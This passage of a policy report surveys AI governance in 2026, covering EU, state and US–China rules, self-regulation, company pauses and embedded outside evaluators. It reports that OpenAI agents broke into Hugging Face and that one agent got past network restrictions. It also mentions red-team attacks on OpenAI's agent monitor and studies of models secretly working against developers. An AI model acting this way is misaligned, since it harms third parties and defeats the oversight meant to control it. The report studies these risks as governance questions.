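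The incident channel may be more useful than the military understanding, but it depends on what companies tell their governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, and California's reporting threshold did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

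Experts also disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger, which would cover the Hugging Face hack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which probably would not cover the hack. A low threshold would give earlier warning but make both governments reveal more about their companies' failures.

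Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has senior officials and regular meetings, but it is also exposed to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The summit went ahead anyway, but a worse dispute might interrupt the talks just when the two countries need the dialogue.

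The table compares what the treaty, the UN forum and the bilateral talks offer for each of the six functions.

| Function | Council of Europe treaty | UN Global Dialogue | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing facts | Members' reports on themselves | Findings of the UN scientific panel | Incident alerts, still undefined |
| Setting norms | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Four areas of convergence | Human involvement in military operations, by Bessent's account |
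| Making binding rules | Yes, once in force, mainly for public bodies | None | None |
| Verifying compliance | National oversight bodies | None | None |
| Enforcing and remedying | National remedies | None | None |
| Representing those affected | Civil society, outside the drafting group | Most states and over 1,000 organisations | Two governments |

### Where binding power exists

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

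The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $40 billion could pay up to $1.2 billion. The penalties California seeks from OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack would probably be far smaller.

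The AI Office's request to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security incidents is the closest the Commission is known to have come to using these powers. It does not appear to have fined either company or ordered them to withdraw a model. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI might have argued that the Act did not cover its July tests. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

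California's SB 53, a 2025 law, imposes its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

OpenAI did not have to report the hack, partly because of how a "critical safety incident" is defined. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it is aimed at getting round the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company can be serious without meeting either test.

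New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The two states have coordinated on how to define AI incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues. This will spare companies from following two definitions, but if the shared definition is narrow, both states will miss the same incidents.

Illinois has gone furthest on verification, by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. Legislators in California and New York considered audits but removed them from their bills. METR could enter OpenAI only because the company invited it, whereas developers covered by the Illinois law will not be able to refuse an audit. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and how much they may see. A company will learn and reveal little if it can replace a critical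 auditor with a friendlier one.

### How far a regional law reaches

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. They can also affect what the company does elsewhere, which Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, calls the "Brussels effect". A company will often follow the strictest rules everywhere if the market that sets them is too valuable to leave and making a separate product for that market costs too much. This partly applies to frontier models, because a developer that tests and secures a model for European customers has done most of that work for its other customers too.

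American states have similar leverage over companies that want to do business with their residents, and California is also home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs bred in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states.

This reach has limits. A company can withhold a product from a strict market, as Meta did with some of its models in the EU in 2024. A Chinese developer with no customers or assets in Europe has little to fear from a European fine. Once a model is free to download, regulators can do little about copies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still download its models and run them on their own computers. The EU's AI Act also does not cover military uses, and no US state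 law can direct the Pentagon.

State AI laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress could override all three state laws with a weaker federal law.

### Provisions that began outside government

The clearest case of non-state influence on these laws is the duty to publish a safety framework. In 2023 the researchers who later formed METR, a small nonprofit, developed the idea that a company should state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections the company would need before continuing. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Other companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, and the EU's code of practice and California's law later included them, so the idea became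 a legal duty in about two years.

Anthropic helped shape the idea, however, so it did not come only from outsiders. Companies still write their own thresholds, which may be one reason they accepted the duty.

California's law, SB 53, has other non-state origins. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored it. In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill usually proposes it to a legislator and helps write it. Tanner and colleagues report that the provisions on incident reporting draw on a study by California experts and on the *International AI Safety Report*. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had the power to sign the experts' advice into law, had asked for the California study after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

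The influence of non-state groups is harder to judge in the European case. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked for some. But after ChatGPT appeared, legislators would probably have noticed the omission without help. Independent experts later wrote the code of practice that explains how developers can comply, and Yoshua Bengio chaired part of the work. The Commission had appointed these experts and had the power to approve the code.

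These successful groups offered specific text to officials who already had the power to use it. Churches and academies have been less influential here. The encyclical and the Rome Declaration came too late to affect laws passed in 2024 and 2025. The Rome Call came early enough, but none of these provisions is known to come from it. Good access is not enough either, since campaigners took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations and still failed to get companies fully covered.

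### Why governments have not gone further

Rivalry between the United States and China is the greatest obstacle to a global agreement. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A treaty that neither country joined would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. Each government also fears that the other would use a slowdown to catch up or pull ahead.

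China and the United States are each building international groups. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. No Western country took part and few African ones did. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership of 24 signatories to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that the two groups would deepen the division. China says it wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), but it has not said it would let UN inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

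The US administration also objects to international control on principle. In a speech quoted by VOA, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. At home, his administration prefers voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and rules out mandatory licensing. Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies in September.

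Yet the same administration held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model this summer, which made allied governments worry about their access to American AI. So it will restrain a developer when it sees a reason to, but it wants to decide alone. Its position may change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. However, the president can veto a bill, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

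Many other governments put growth first. In June, thirty-four countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Global Dialogue's chairs, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not stop innovation. Countries with little AI are more likely to support safety rules if the rules come with computing power, training and access.

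### Whether to copy the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded on a bargain of this kind. Under its 1957 statute, it helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar body for superintelligence. It would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers release their systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the next month.

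The best argument for this model is that it would provide independent verification, which no current international arrangement on AI offers. Rivals could rely on the inspectors without trusting each other. Advanced chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, so an agency could count them and track where they go, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

Critics point out that a trained model is easier to copy and hide than uranium. A more serious problem is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full IAEA inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers most closely, because the most dangerous systems are in the United States and China. Both countries also have a veto in the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA refers serious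 violations. It also took 17 years to get from President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for a nuclear agency to the treaty's entry into force.

The UN's advisory body on AI considered an international agency in 2024 but did not recommend one at that stage. Kerry and his Brookings colleagues likewise call centralisation premature. The events of 2026 weaken the argument that the danger is too uncertain to justify inspectors, but have not made the United States or China more willing to admit them.

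### Whether to copy the money-laundering blacklist

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its standards. Experts from other governments review each country's laws and how well they work. FATF publicly lists countries with serious failings, and banks then treat transactions with them as riskier. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

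Robert Trager and his co-authors drew on FATF and civil aviation in their 2023 plan for AI. An international body would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or export specialised chips to them. A few willing governments could start the scheme without waiting for all 193 UN member states. The international body would examine regulators rather than companies' models, so fewer trade secrets would have to cross borders.

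Using the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for AI governance has drawbacks. FATF's wealthy founding members wrote the standards that poorer countries later had to meet, and an AI version could exclude the same countries that have had little say in AI governance so far. Some governments have used FATF's rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to harass charities. A country can also pass the right laws and enforce them badly, so FATF now tries to assess results as well.

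The largest difficulty is again the United States. Refusing to sell chips works against countries that need to buy them, but American companies design most of the best AI chips. Peer review might still have some effect. In 2016 FATF criticised the United States for letting people hide who owned companies, and in 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most companies to report their owners. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted American companies from that law. A similar body for AI might help American legislators pass a law on frontier developers, but it could not stop a later administration from abandoning the law.

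## Self-regulation by AI companies and the role of outside evaluators

California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own. The law therefore relies on self-regulation, in which companies set rules for themselves and decide how to apply them. Since 2023 the companies have also formed an industry association, made promises to two American presidents and invited outside researchers to check their work. Those researchers come closer to verifying what developers do than any church, academy or UN panel has, though the developers set the terms of those checks.

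### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the oldest frontier safety framework, shows how a company sets thresholds of danger, tests its models against them and promises safeguards. Version 3.0, from February, has four thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
- It could help expert teams to make weapons of this kind that might do far more damage than COVID-19.
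- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- It could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

For the last threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

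If a model crosses the first threshold, Anthropic promises to run filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays people who find ways around the filters. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filters.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff set out the evidence in a risk report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the company may go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision.

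Anthropic used to list the specific controls required at each level of danger. For future models it now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, because it found the lists too rigid. This makes the policy easier to adapt but harder to check. An outsider can find out whether a company has installed a particular control, but Anthropic admits that honest experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

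### What the Frontier Model Forum does

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. If one company finds a trick that gets past its filters, the others can check whether the same trick works on theirs.

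Sharing of this kind is fairly easy to arrange because every member gains from it. The forum is much less useful when a member would gain by cutting corners, since it doesn't audit or penalise members. At the end of 2024, its members included neither xAI nor any Chinese company.

Older industries show how much penalties matter. American chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members had cut their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme had no real sanctions at the time.

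Nuclear power companies did better at regulating themselves after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up an institute that inspects and grades every American plant and shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's insurer takes the grades into account, and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. Each owner could also expect to suffer if another company's reactor melted down. AI companies might come to see each other's accidents as a similar threat, but they have not given the Frontier Model Forum powers comparable to the institute's.

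### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects from safety testing to watermarks, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent.

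The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored more than two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would be only about 21 percent. The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The best result, 92 percent for watermarking, is misleading because many companies passed without making any images or audio.

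These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a company had acted because of its pledge or would have done the same anyway. But the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so the public had little besides these disclosures by which to judge the companies.

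In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute concluded that safety frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a project.

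The institute built some of its own campaign priorities into the index. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. But Wang and colleagues used a different method and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, so the order of the companies is more reliable than the grades. Neither study can establish whether a safeguard would work against a determined attacker.

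### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

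Anthropic still makes two narrower promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary to do so. It has not promised to stop development if the race is close and even one competitor lacks strong safety measures.

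Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve little, but any developer can make the same argument, including a competitor that considers Anthropic careless. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

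In Anthropic's defence, a company that admits it won't pause alone gives legislators better information than one that makes a promise it would break. Anthropic also recommended that third parties eventually judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause too. Anthropic's promise had applied whatever its competitors did, which made it admirable but hard to keep. Biologists in 1974, by contrast, could stop their experiments knowing that their main competitors had signed the same letter.

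### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI had already suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the suspension. The company published the paper the day before it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

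On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. After one of its agents got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

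These decisions show that developers can stop expensive work at short notice, even while competing with each other. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to a pause. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, so carrying on as before could have led to lawsuits, stricter laws and more break-ins. The companies also paused in overlapping weeks, so neither risked falling far behind the other. Anthropic still released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

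Each company decided without outside approval what to stop and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI said it would restart training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI was slow to stop the training run of 20 September, and an independent observer could have settled whether it was.

The pauses followed accidents, whereas safety frameworks are meant to make a company stop before one happens. An accident can make caution the profitable choice for a few weeks. A company that reaches a danger threshold without an accident will have far less reason to stop, because its customers, investors and regulators will have seen nothing go wrong.

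### From an employees' letter to the White House Accord

Some of the pressure for restraint came from inside the companies. In the summer, at least 1,300 employees asked the US government, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. These employees have leverage that Nobel laureates lack, because a company can't train models without them. To use it, they would have to refuse to do certain work, as the biologists did in 1974.

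In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he wrote it after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of existential dangers. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

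Admitting outside evaluators was the easiest step to take alone, since a company can do it without slowing down. Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had called for compulsory outside testing and, according to The Decoder, a government agency with the power to block unsafe models.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that monitoring. An independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

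This goes further than the Rome Call, whose signatories report on themselves. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that checked different things.

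The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Most of the accord had therefore not yet been carried out more than two months after the signing.

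The accord may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could act against one that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit. The FTC has already opened an investigation of the industry. A separate federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February. According to Crowell & Moring, it will work with religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies. This gives churches a more direct route to American officials than an encyclical does.

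### What outside evaluators may see

METR has more experience checking frontier developers than any other non-state scientific institution. It began inside another research nonprofit and became independent in late 2023. In 2025 Anthropic let METR interview key employees and read an unredacted report on whether Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, along with an internal critique of the report.

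In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see the written reasoning the models produce before answering. Each company decided which non-public evidence METR could reveal, but had no editorial control over the conclusions.

METR has also tested whether companies would notice misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several, and companies can fix such flaws once someone finds them.

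METR relies on companies to invite it, but it has still criticised their work. In May it judged that part of an Anthropic risk report, on AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR kept its access after this criticism and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next report.

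METR's conclusion did not oblige Anthropic to change anything. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out too much for readers to judge it, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

### What embedded evaluators would change

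In an ordinary evaluation, researchers test a nearly finished model or read a report the company has prepared. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access similar to an employee's, and could follow training as it happens, talk to engineers and come across incidents nobody had planned to mention. If California is right that OpenAI publicly disclosed only some of its loss-of-control incidents, a researcher with employee-level access might have noticed.

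On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published.

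OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators may speak only to certain people, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to investigate internal incidents, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

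| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section of one risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against the company | Four months; may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
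| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can reasonably say that these are first projects and that nobody has agreed on standards for such work. Its agreement with Apollo also forbids it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. But in October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. CNBC reports that two of them said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

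### Who chooses and who pays

METR received free computing credits but no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI. These are its usual terms, according to its *Featured Research*. The nonprofit raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. Few other evaluators have that security. OpenAI describes its use of outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to Stan Ventures' summary of the post, assessors receive money or cheap computing, and payment never depends on the result.

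Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer with which they do significant other business. Faculty may still do honest work, but a harsh finding could hurt Accenture's sales.

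Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Many American bank examiners work for an agency funded by fees from the banks it supervises, so payment by the industry isn't necessarily a problem. But banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas no law stops Anthropic from ending its arrangement with METR. Illinois will, however, require independent audits.

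An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013, auditors were instead assigned to some factories at random. A central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

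AI companies could copy most of Gujarat's audit system without a new law. The signatories of the White House Accord could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign evaluators to them. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second evaluator would also need access to confidential systems. Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, which probably made honest reports more effective.

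### Knowledge and speed against the conflict of interest

The best argument for self-regulation is that developers know most about their systems. An official who wants to test whether a model can hide its intentions needs its training records and people who can interpret them, and most of those people work for the companies. A regulator with legal power would still need that expertise, and governments have faced this problem before. Amodei suggests basing an AI agency on the US Federal Aviation Administration, but that agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

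Companies can also act quickly. METR began working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, whereas the European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for frontier models until a year after they took effect. Companies can also try out ideas that legislators later adopt, such as safety frameworks.

But a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it improves them. Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy in the three months after it dropped its promise to pause. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but no legislature had to approve them. The companies' interests also affect what they ask of governments. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

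Self-regulation does least for people outside the industry. None of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study met the standard for helping citizens understand what AI can do and where it fails. A San Francisco company's framework may protect people in Nairobi from a biological attack, but those people have no say in how much risk the company may take on their behalf. Outside evaluators don't solve this, because they are experts on models and nobody chose them to represent the public.

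Companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them design tests and safeguards, but not to let them decide alone whether they have passed, since a failing result could cost them billions of dollars.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing or pausing AI development in some circumstances. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such offer depends on other large companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify. But a joint pause might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition.

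Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years. No court has ruled on an agreement to delay AI for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that cheap work would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that an association could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful.

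Antitrust law is strict partly because companies have colluded to delay safety improvements. In 1969 American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise call an agreement a safety pause while using it to raise prices or keep out a new competitor.

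Antitrust law still leaves companies considerable freedom. Any company may pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August. Competitors can usually share information about dangerous flaws and develop technical safety standards together, provided they don't use this cooperation to disguise agreements on prices or release dates. They may also jointly ask the government for stricter rules. Antitrust law therefore doesn't justify keeping out independent auditors or opposing a law that would bind all companies equally.

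Companies would need the government's help for a real joint slowdown. They could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would sue. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which protects companies that join certain government-approved agreements. The government used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Chinese developers would still need permission from Beijing. Amodei's proposal for coordinating the pace of AI thus depends on approval from the administration of a president who has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".
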